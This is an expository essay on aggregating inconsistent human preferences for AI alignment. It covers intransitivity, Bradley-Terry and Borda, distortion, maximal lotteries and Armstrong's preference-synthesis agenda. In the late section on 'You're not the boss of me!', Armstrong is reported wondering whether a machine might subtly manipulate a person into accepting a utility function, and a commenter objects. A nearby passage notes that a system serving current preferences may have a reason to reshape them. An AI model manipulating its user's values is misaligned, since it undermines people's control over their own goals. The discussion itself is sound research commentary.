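Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for the arcade over the bakery, 1.0 for the bakery over the cinema and 0.4 for the cinema over the arcade. Residents then made these choices 73%, 73% and 60% of the time. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best utility for an option is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of options:

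- Arcade: (1.0 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2
- Bakery: (−1.0 + 1.0)/3 = 0
- Cinema: (−1.0 + 0.4)/3 = −0.2

Subtracting the gaps between these utilities from the observed log-odds leaves the cyclic part:

| Choice | Observed log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade over bakery | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bakery over cinema | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cinema over arcade | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum round the loop | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

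The arcade ranks above the cinema, although residents usually chose the cinema over the arcade. The ranking accounts for only 11% of the squared log-odds of their choices (0.24 out of 2.16). A planner who saw only the three utilities could not tell how poorly the ranking fits those choices, so Jiang and colleagues want every ranking to come with a measure of its reliability.

The cyclic part also shows where a ranking fails. In an example from the HodgeRank paper, food lovers may not agree on any order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then occur only among similar options, and the ranking between the groups is reliable. When people have compared only some of the pairs, longer cycles can also occur. Six options may form a cycle even though every fully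 compared set of three is consistent. HodgeRank measures these longer cycles separately.

An older way to remove cycles is to delete as few comparisons as possible. In the town's case, deleting any one of the three is enough, but each deletion leaves a different option on top. If we delete the weakest, the cinema over the arcade, we get the same order as HodgeRank. If all three were equally strong, we would have to pick one to delete arbitrarily, while HodgeRank would give a tie. An advantage of deletion is that it keeps every comparison that isn't part of a cycle, whereas HodgeRank can overrule those too. But finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, while HodgeRank needs only an ordinary regression.

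niplav (2023), a pseudonymous researcher, compared two such repairs on seven criteria and found that two of the criteria are incompatible, so no repair can satisfy them all. Preferences between gambles are harder still. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tries two ways of representing inconsistent ones and finds neither satisfactory.

### More detail exposes more cycles

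Whether a cycle appears depends on how the observer describes the options. Counting "the last apple" as a separate option removed the dinner guest's contradiction. Dong and colleagues show that adding detail can also create a contradiction.

Programs that score chatbots' answers usually work from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each answer. Two answers with the same numbers must get the same score. Suppose the town's description records only whether an option offers entertainment, so the arcade and the cinema look identical. Residents chose one of them over the bakery two thirds of the time and chose the other over the bakery one third of the time. These rates average out to 50%, which hides the cycle. If the description also records whether the option sells food, all three look different and the cycle reappears.

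Dong and colleagues prove that the prediction error of any utility function r divides exactly into two parts:

L(r) − L* = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q)

The left side is the error of r beyond L*, the smallest error any model could achieve, including models without utilities. On the right, p is the actual choice rate for a pair, p̃ is the rate after averaging over options with the same description, and q is the rate the utilities predict. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss, since it measures what the description leaves out. The second is the agreement cost, which measures how far the remaining choices are from fitting any single set of utilities.

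For the town's original cycle, the total is 0.057 per comparison with either description. This total is all embedding loss with the entertainment-only description and all agreement cost with the full description.

They tested this on joke ratings (the Jester data set), rankings of sushi types, and people's judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

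If total error rises as the description becomes more detailed, the cause is probably how the scores were fitted, not the cycles themselves. When the extra detail only adds information, a learner can ignore it, so the lowest total error it can reach shouldn't rise. The better-supported finding is that more detail stops helping once cycles account for most of the error, because no set of utilities can remove that part. Training the embedding and the scores together doesn't reliably find the best level of detail. In a simulation with ten rounds of joint training, the total error grew.

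If utilities capture too little detail, even the best-fitting ones can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can happen when utilities are weighted sums of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so a few features that matter in many other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous preference.

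### Models that keep the cycles

Instead of repairing a cycle, a model can represent it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each answer an ordinary score r and also an arrow. In the simplest version, the log-odds of choosing X over Y are

r(X) − r(Y) + k × sin(angle from X's arrow to Y's arrow)

The number k sets the strength of the cyclic part. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle, because each one beats the next by the same amount. With scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 and a k of 0.92, this formula reproduces all three log-odds in the HodgeRank example.

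An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses arrows alone. In two dimensions, an arrow beats only the arrows less than half a turn ahead of it. The arrows of a cycle point all the way round the circle, so no other arrow can beat them all. The model therefore couldn't represent a fourth plan that almost everyone in the town preferred to the other three. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any number of dimensions, there is some cycle that no other arrow can beat entirely. Adding a separate score solves this, because an option with a high enough score beats all the others.

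They compared the designs on artificial data that contained both a cycle and a favourite. The combined model learned the favourite faster than a four-dimensional arrow model and was more accurate in the end, while a two-dimensional arrow model failed to learn the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test in which a model has to tell good answers from bad ones, the differences were small:

| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | Best arrows-only model | Best combined model |
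|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Huang and colleagues stress the gain on questions with several equally good answers, but the Llama model answered only one more question correctly out of 102. The benchmark's questions also have agreed correct answers, so the results are weak evidence about cycles in people's preferences.

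The scores in the combined model would measure the ranking part cleanly only if the arrows averaged zero. In a trained model, the arrows averaged (0.13, −0.51), which suggests that they had also absorbed some of the ranking.

If we represent a cycle in people's choices, a machine has nothing to maximise, because every option in the cycle loses to another. If we know only how often people choose each option over each of the others, we also can't work out whether they would accept the bakery for certain over a coin toss between the arcade and the cinema.

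### Hidden differences between people

Pooling people's choices can give a surprising result even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 residents rank the arcade first, the bakery second and the cinema third, and 40 rank the bakery first, the cinema second and the arcade third. The arcade beats each of the others by 60 to 40. An observer who pools all the comparisons and fits a Bradley–Terry model will nevertheless put the bakery on top:

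| Option | Share preferring it to each other option | Average | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 40% (arcade), 100% (cinema) | 70% | 0.31 |
| Arcade | 60% (bakery), 60% (cinema) | 60% | 0 |
| Cinema | 40% (arcade), 0% (bakery) | 20% | −1.24 |

The fitted utilities predict that 58% of residents will choose the bakery over the arcade, when in fact 40% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this with hidden context, anything that affects people's answers but that the learner can't see. Here the hidden context is the group a resident belongs to, but it could also be a person's mood or the instructions she was given. They prove that when hidden context affects the answers and people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an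 option to each of the others. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the option's utility, so the options with the highest actual average win rates must have the highest utilities.

The bakery may well deserve to win. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank the arcade last. Whether it is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, and their rankings don't show that. Both of the following cases fit the same rankings:

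| | Utilities for the 60 (A, B, C) | Utilities for the 40 (A, B, C) | Average for arcade | Average for bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it has. But if the hidden differences spread people's utilities in the same way for every option, the Bradley–Terry order normally matches the order of averages.

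They also give an example in which the exception fails. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to university, and asks users whether they want to hear about a grant for students from poor families. Suppose 20% of users would gain 10 from the information and the other 80% would lose 1 by reading it. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but 80% of the feedback is against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

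### What else affects the winner

The bakery wins only because the cinema is included, even though everyone prefers the bakery to the cinema. If residents had compared only the arcade and the bakery, the arcade would have won. With the cinema included, the arcade wins only if its supporters make up more than two thirds of the town.

Adding near-copies of an option can also change which option wins. Suppose the town adds three more arcades that differ only in their colour, and residents split evenly between any two arcades. Each arcade now has an average of 54% and the bakery has 52%, so an arcade wins again. This is a practical problem for chatbots, because a language model often generates many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, although someone still has to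 decide what counts as close.

How developers prepare the data can also change the result. Before fitting a model, some replace the split on each pair of options with the majority's choice, assuming that the minority's answers are noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. The arcade wins both of its comparisons, so this step would put it back on top.

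People who know how the method works can exploit it. If 21 of the arcade's 60 supporters pretend to like the bakery least, the share preferring the bakery to the cinema falls from 100% to 79%, and the bakery's average drops to 59.5%, just below the arcade's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback to AI developers have the same incentive. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove this incentive entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance or letting one voter decide the result can sometimes reward a voter for lying.

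### A range of utilities for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option gets a mean and a spread, and the chance of choosing X over Y is the chance that a random draw from X's distribution is higher than one from Y's. A wide spread is a sign that something hidden affects how people judge the option.

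They tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbots' answers. For half of the comparisons, people had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The learner couldn't see which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each method scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

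| Training data | Score used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution to score answers helped only when the score was its low end, the level that the utility would exceed 99% of the time. An answer that is both helpful and harmful has a high mean utility but a very low utility at that level. Using the mean gave worse results than using an ordinary score.

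The method also detected that the data mixed two instructions. The visible features explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

Scoring by the low end gives a small group nearly a veto. That makes sense when the group objects that an answer is dangerous, but is less appealing when 2% of residents can't stand cinemas. The distributions also don't record which people like what, so they can show that people are divided on both the arcade and the cinema, but not whether those who dislike one are those who like the other.

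### How far pooled choices can miss the average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the results of pooling can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any choice could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility they might have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which β again multiplies the utility gaps.

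Their central example has a small group with a strong preference. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of the residents give the arcade a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The rest give the arcade 0 and every other option 0.1. The first group chooses the arcade over any given alternative 99% of the time, and the second group does so 38% of the time. Over all residents, that comes to

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% = 50%

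The alternatives also split 50–50 against each other, so every pair of options looks like a tie. Yet the arcade's average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of each alternative. If there are many alternatives, an observer with one answer from each person can only guess which option is best, and will almost always pick one of the alternatives. Choice rates understate the strong preference because they can't go above 100%, however much someone wants the arcade.

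Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is 2.53. The Borda count, and so the usual Bradley–Terry method, is worse. Its distortion has been proved to be at most the square of this number, 6.4 in the example, and at least roughly β for large β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. If the system also has to stay close to an earlier version of itself, as chatbot developers usually require, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

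These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real chatbots come to them. But the same reasoning applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on AI models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Collecting a second answer from each person can help a great deal. If half of all answers favour the arcade over the bakery, everyone may be indifferent, or half the town may love arcades and the other half hate them. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person answers twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong views will rarely do so. Detecting these contradictions requires keeping track of which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly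 mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify what types of people there are and how common each is. A developer could then maximise average utility, or choose a rule that gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly.

### Choosing a mixture

When every option loses to some other option, we can choose at random from a mixture, which gives each option a probability. A maximal lottery is a mixture that no single option or other mixture beats on average. To compare two mixtures, we draw one option from each and see which one people prefer.

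For the town's first cycle, where every pair splits two thirds to one third, the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. In the HodgeRank example, with choice rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, it gives the arcade 41%, the bakery 18% and the cinema 41%. HodgeRank put the bakery above the cinema, but the lottery gives the cinema more than twice the bakery's chance. The cinema helps the mixture because it beats the arcade, which beats the bakery.

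*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this rule for training chatbots. A related method, Nash learning from human feedback, approaches such a mixture by training a chatbot to produce answers that people prefer to those of its own earlier versions. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, even when the chatbot has to stay close to an earlier version. The proof relies on the fact that no alternative beats the mixture on average. An alternative with a much higher average utility than the mixture would win too many comparisons against it for this to hold.

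The maximal lottery has a better worst case, but it doesn't give a better result every time. In the example with 60 and 40 residents, the arcade beats both other options, so the lottery always chooses it. In case 1 above, the arcade gives an average utility of 0.60, while the bakery, which Borda chose, gives 0.94. The lottery protects a minority only when the majority preferences form a cycle.

A mixture is also easier to use for some decisions than for others. A chatbot can give different answers to different users, and a town could vary the films at its cinema. But the town has only one building to decide about, so using a mixture for that decision means drawing lots.

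*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses mixtures to evaluate AI systems, counting every system with a positive share as a joint winner. It estimates a separate mixture for each kind of task or user. In principle, this handles some of the conflicts that come from hidden context by making the context visible. The method also corrects for people seeing only a few of the systems on any given task.

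Small changes in who takes part can greatly change the result. If the arcade's supporters fell from 60 to 49, the lottery would switch from always choosing the arcade to always choosing the bakery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found similar sensitivity in comparisons of language models. In English-language comparisons, one model beat all the others, so the lottery always chose it, while in other languages the lottery was a mixture of models. The paper proposes choosing the mixture with the best guaranteed result over a range of plausible populations, but someone must still decide how wide that range should be.

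## Reconciling one person's conflicting preferences

Tom wants to smoke but wishes he didn't want to. His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much weight to give them. Meta-preferences offer a way to settle conflicts between one person's preferences without choosing between them at random.

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences and meta-preferences into a single utility function. He explains it in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The method has five steps:

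1. Find the preferences in the person's mental models.
2. Generalise them to situations the person has never considered.
3. Put them on a common scale.
4. Add them up, giving more weight to the ones the person holds more strongly.
5. Let the person's meta-preferences adjust the weights and, if they are strong enough, the method itself.

### Finding preferences in the mind

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in only one respect. His example is someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema. She pictures the film, herself and the friend, and judges that the evening would be better with the friend there. Almost everything else could change without affecting this judgement, so it gives no general rule about what she wants.

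Armstrong looks for these judgements in the mind because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes. What people say is unreliable too. But someone who lies in court usually knows that her words differ from what she has in mind, and Armstrong counts what she has in mind as her preference. He accepts that this is a normative assumption.

Nobody can yet read such judgements directly. Armstrong hopes that better brain scanners will help, and in the meantime he would rely on what people say when they are likely to be honest. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that too many parts of the agenda are designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, but large networks that learned their own features then did better. The same may happen with preferences, although something would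 still have to lead a network to separate what people want from everything else that predicts their behaviour.

### Generalising to unfamiliar situations

A fear of being mugged in an alley might generalise to a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Other preferences could generalise in several ways. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into separate bins. When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a red cube, or put it in a spare bin for things in between. All three rules are consistent with every preference the robot already had.

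People face the same difficulty when a country elects a leader who begins to act like a dictator. They may think that citizens should resist tyranny but also put up with election results they dislike. This situation has features of both, so these preferences don't settle what to do. Armstrong considers such gaps in people's preferences a harder problem than contradictions between them.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that some concepts are too poorly understood to generalise. For example, he values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He argued that standard machine learning won't solve this, because people try to work out what such concepts mean by doing philosophy, and nobody understands that process well enough to teach it to a machine. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning wouldn't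 solve the problem, but he thought the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world.

Moving the problem to another step doesn't solve it, and Armstrong later worked on it directly. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares it to physicists giving up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Some results that relied on the ether were still useful, but physicists had to find a new framework and extend those results to it. A goal built on a concept that breaks down has to be extended in the same way. In 2019 he had been more cautious, advising that we avoid futures so strange that our moral categories stop working, because an unforeseen loss there seems more likely than an unforeseen gain.

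### Three preferences about bacon

*Resolving human values completely and adequately* illustrates the next steps with someone who likes bacon, wants to be slim and might dislike the idea of liposuction. The post leaves the weights open, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose Ben gives bacon a weight of 50, slimness 50 and avoiding liposuction 60. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 1 on each preference, and its utility is

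50 × bacon + 50 × slimness + 60 × no liposuction

| Plan | Bacon | Slimness | No liposuction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| Bacon at weekends | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 125 |
| No bacon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| Bacon every day and liposuction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The compromise wins. Armstrong expects this to happen often, because few of a person's preferences are exact opposites.

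Ben has never thought about liposuction, so the weight of 60 needs explaining. He will oppose it if someone introduces it with "lazy people can cheat by...", but he won't mind it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by...". In the second case the weight would be 0, and the last plan would win. Armstrong would have the machine consider many futures in which Ben forms a view without undue influence, and average the weights across them. If the weight is 80 in three quarters of those futures and 0 in the rest, the average is 60.

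The real Ben will end up at 80 or at 0, so by using 60 the machine will be acting on a weight he never holds. If he also wants to agree with the machine about his own values, the machine can satisfy that wish by nudging him towards 60.

### Choosing the common scale

The table gives daily bacon a slimness score of 0 because it is the worst of the four plans for Ben's figure. Armstrong's usual rule, described in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, sets 0 at the worst result the person could bring about if he tried, and 1 at the best. Ben could make himself far heavier than daily bacon would, so under this rule daily bacon might score 0.8 for slimness and weekend bacon 0.94. With the same weights, daily bacon now totals 150 and weekend bacon 137, so the choice changes even though nothing about Ben has changed.

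A reader of that post pointed out that the scale depends heavily on what the person "could" do. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe could achieve about 8 billion times more by controlling all of it than by controlling one person's share. For someone whose preferences are easier to satisfy, the factor might be 2 or 100. Armstrong answered that the scale should use what the person could realistically do. The reader replied that two people with identical values but different abilities would then get different utility functions. Armstrong defended this because the scale is meant to measure how much more a preference is satisfied when the person works for it than when they work against it. He also conceded that the result depends on when it is calculated, and claimed only that the method was better than the alternatives he knew.

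*Relative exchange rate between preferences* suggests copying the trade-offs people actually make. The machine could find out how much weight Ben would accept gaining in return for daily bacon at breakfast. Stretching the slimness scale would then do no harm, because the weighting of slimness would rise from 50 to 250 to compensate. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it works only where Ben has some idea of the trade. He has no settled exchange rate between, say, privacy and a lifespan of a thousand years.

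### Why adding isn't always enough

Ben's preferences came with scores for every plan, but a partial preference often compares just two things. Armstrong first planned to give the preferred option half a point, take half a point from the other, and add up the results. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E. A and B then both get 1 point, even though she prefers A to B. If she also prefers B to F, B overtakes A because she has compared it with more things.

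*Toy model piece 5* replaces this with a calculation much like HodgeRank's. It looks for the utilities that minimise the sum, over all the comparisons, of

weight × (weight − utility gap)²

The weight appears twice because Armstrong treats a strong preference as both a large gap in utility and an important one to match. If A over B, B over C and A over C all have a weight of 1, no utilities can make all three gaps equal to 1. The best fit has gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

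If the person has never compared two groups of options with each other, the method gives both groups the same average utility, which is only a guess. This produced odd results for the sorting robot, which disliked seeing eggs move along the conveyor belt towards the exit but had never compared an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else. The fitted function gave an egg at the start of the belt a higher utility than an egg on the floor.

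Armstrong also doubts that people want to add up every kind of preference. Someone who wants to be both honest and brave may not accept being a coward in return for a little more honesty. For preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, *A theory of human values* proposes a smooth minimum, a formula whose result depends mostly on the lowest score. A life that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for bravery has a higher sum than one that scores 0.5 for both, but a lower minimum.

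A minimum can protect other preferences too. One reader imagined a machine that gives a little weight to not wiping out beetles. It could keep a few beetles in a box and use almost everything else for whatever raises the total fastest. Armstrong agreed that a soft minimum would handle this better than a sum.

### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

Suppose Ben also thinks that short-term pleasures shouldn't matter so much to him, and that this meta-preference has a weight of 40. In the sorting-robot model, a meta-preference can lower the weight of a preference it opposes by up to its own weight, but never below zero. Bacon's weight falls from 50 to 10:

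| Plan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 110 | 70 |
| Bacon at weekends | 125 | 101 |
| No bacon | 110 | 110 |
| Bacon every day and liposuction | 100 | 60 |

Ben should now give up bacon. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 10, bacon would keep a weight of 40 and weekend bacon would still score higher, by 119 to 110. So a vague wish to be disciplined doesn't override everything Ben enjoys.

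Other meta-preferences concern how to reconcile preferences. Someone may want to give less weight to a preference that she expresses differently each time, or may want her values to be simple. *Toy model #6* suggests that rationality can be treated the same way, as one means people use to resolve their contradictions.

Armstrong works through a case from population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off. A person has a vague wish for as much total wellbeing as possible, some egalitarian preferences, many examples in mind from history and fiction, and a liking for simple theories. A philosopher might use the liking for simple theories to argue for total wellbeing alone. Armstrong's method raises the weight on total wellbeing but keeps the egalitarian preferences and the examples, so it avoids worlds that do extremely well on one of the three and terribly on another.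 He is reluctant to discard any preference completely, because he thinks most imagined AI catastrophes involve a utility function that is too simple. He admits that the order in which the person hears the philosophical arguments could change the result.

The strongest practical worry about this step is that people are poor judges of how to reason about their values. *Some Comments* warns that they often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Armstrong responded to a similar complaint by saying he would give terrible meta-preferences less weight and ordinary preferences more. That is sensible, but someone other than the person has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible.

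### Why he wants a utility function

Armstrong's main reason for building a utility function from preferences that don't form one is stability. Suppose Ana prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €1 for each swap to something she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to get C, then B, then A again, and is €3 poorer. Armstrong expects anyone who can change her own preferences to remove such patterns eventually, and would rather choose a good utility function now than let her drift into an arbitrary one. Utility functions are also easier to apply in new situations, or to transfer from a person to a machine.

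This argument is much stronger against cycles in someone's preferences than against gaps in them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country with no political freedom. She may be unable to rank them, even if she is offered €100 to stay. She could still lose money by trading staying with the €100 for leaving, then trading leaving for staying without it. She can prevent this without a complete ranking by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

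Armstrong also rejects reflective equilibrium, a goal many philosophers favour, in which a person revises her preferences and meta-preferences until they agree. He objects that someone who cares about nothing is already in equilibrium, so a person who seeks it can give up things that matter to her. He would accept a messy utility function that keeps most of what she cares about.

### Nothing to check the result against

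Armstrong says that he constructs a person's utility function rather than discovers it. Charlie Steiner, who has written on similar methods, argued that a person is a collection of atoms, and that preferences appear only when someone describes those atoms with a particular model of people. Once we have chosen the model and the method, he said, there are no further "actual" preferences for a machine to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed, and gave this as one reason for using the word "synthesis".

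Two reasonable designers could therefore build different utility functions for Ben without either making an error. Armstrong hopes that the differences won't matter much as long as each result is adequate, meaning roughly that it respects most of what Ben wants and avoids disasters. He relies partly on Ben's own preferences to avoid disasters, since a strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh any odd combination of weaker preferences that favors it. The method removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it doesn't make people morally better, so if Ben is selfish, his utility function will be selfish too.

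A reader who took seriously moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, worried that if one moral theory is correct, a method that gives it only a small share of the world's resources could be a terrible mistake. Armstrong said he would defer to such a theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but he thought this very unlikely. The reader proposed instead that we avoid fixing anyone's values until philosophers understand their own methods better.

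People may also reject the result because a machine produced it. If a machine tells Ben what he really wants, he may insist that he wants something else. Armstrong calls this problem "You're not the boss of me!" and isn't sure how to solve it. He suggests that the machine can ignore Ben's objection if Ben would object equally to every answer, and take it into account if Ben would object to some answers less. Armstrong also suggests involving Ben in building the function.

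Armstrong went further and wondered whether a machine with a safe enough utility function might subtly manipulate Ben into accepting that function. A commenter replied that Ben would trust the machine even less if he found out, and asked why it shouldn't just let him change the function. The commenter seems right, because if there is nothing to check the machine's answer against, it has little basis for overruling Ben when he rejects that answer.

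### Leaving the gaps open

Some economists would infer less from conflicting choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under every relevant condition, including the wording and timing of the question. If Tom chooses a week ahead not to smoke but chooses on the evening to smoke, they rank neither option above the other, so they don't have to decide which choice reflects his real preference.

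This rule never produces a cycle. A cycle would mean that Ana never picks B when A is available, never picks C when B is available, and never picks A when C is available, so she couldn't pick anything from a menu of all three. She might still pick A over B, B over C, and C over A when she sees only two options at a time, but her choice from the full menu prevents a cycle in the ranking. If she picks A from that menu, the rule ranks A above B and B above C but leaves A and C unranked, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available.

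But the rule may leave most of the interesting questions unanswered. Taken literally, it would leave at least one pair of patients unranked for most participants in the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard some choices, such as those made when people misunderstand the options. They could discard Ben's choice of the tin of anchovies if he misread the label. Discarding such choices lets the rule rank more options, but economists need evidence other than the choices themselves to justify it.

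A gap can be useful to a machine because it marks a decision that the machine should leave to Ben, or at least ask him about. Armstrong's method would return a number instead, and the machine couldn't tell from the number whether it came from a firm preference or from an average over futures in which Ben disagrees with himself.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many behavioural economists go further and assume that people have consistent preferences hidden by errors. They therefore ask what someone would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Critics call this preference purification. Economists using this approach would probably treat Tom's evening cigarette as a failure of self-control and take his plan to quit as his real preference.

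Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attack the assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this inner agent exists. In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may still find whichever he sees first more appealing. His choice then contains no error to correct, so we still don't know whether he "truly" prefers cake or fruit.

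This argument is persuasive about the cafeteria, but some purification is still useful. Ben would want someone to tell him that he had picked up anchovies. Armstrong's method includes this kind of correction. If Ben wants to be slim only because he expects it to make him happier, the method gives weight to happiness and reduces the weight of slimness if he is wrong about the connection. Correcting for weak will or a changing mood is riskier, because the observer then decides which of Ben's states reflects what he really wants.

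Armstrong and these critics agree that people don't have a complete set of preferences to discover. Sugden draws the opposite practical conclusion to Armstrong's. He would judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, which doesn't require working out a utility function for them.

### Aligning AI with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than a person's preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, which would differ between systems.

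They argue, in part, that a bare preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone who calls a research paper novel has compared it with what was already known, and someone who calls an action helpful has considered what the other person was trying to do. A machine that learns only which option a person preferred may generalise in ways that person wouldn't endorse. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first judges the options separately by each of her values, then weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and finally acts on a ranking that may leave some options uncompared.

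They also argue that people's preferences change. People adapt to what is available to them, even in an oppressive society, and they sometimes change their values deliberately. The later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones, so more information won't show which to serve. A system that serves only current preferences may also have a reason to make them easier to satisfy.

The preferences that developers collect are usually narrower than they seem. When people judge how well a chatbot's answer follows an instruction, they are judging whether it is a good answer, not whether it is good for the user's life as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions for limited jobs such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people readily trade time against comfort or quality against cost. They object to using the same method for an assistant that helps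 someone with everything for years.

A defender of preferences has several answers. Standards have to come from somewhere, and if people negotiate them, what each person wants will affect the outcome. Standards also conflict. A good assistant should be honest and kind, so someone still has to decide how to weigh the two when the truth will hurt. Many of the things that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues care about can be preferences too, including a parent's concern for a child or Tom's wish to want something else. And a standard that other people agreed on may reflect what Ben wants even less than a badly fitted utility function would.

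One of these answers is that preferences can depend on social norms and on other people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this still treats preferences as the foundation, when the foundation should be the values and reasons behind them. The disagreement matters most when someone wants something unacceptable. Armstrong would include a cruel preference in that person's utility function and leave it to a later step to combine it with other people's, whereas the standards for an assistant could rule out helping with it from the start. The two views are closer for ordinary requests, because an assistant has to work out what its user wants to do its job well.

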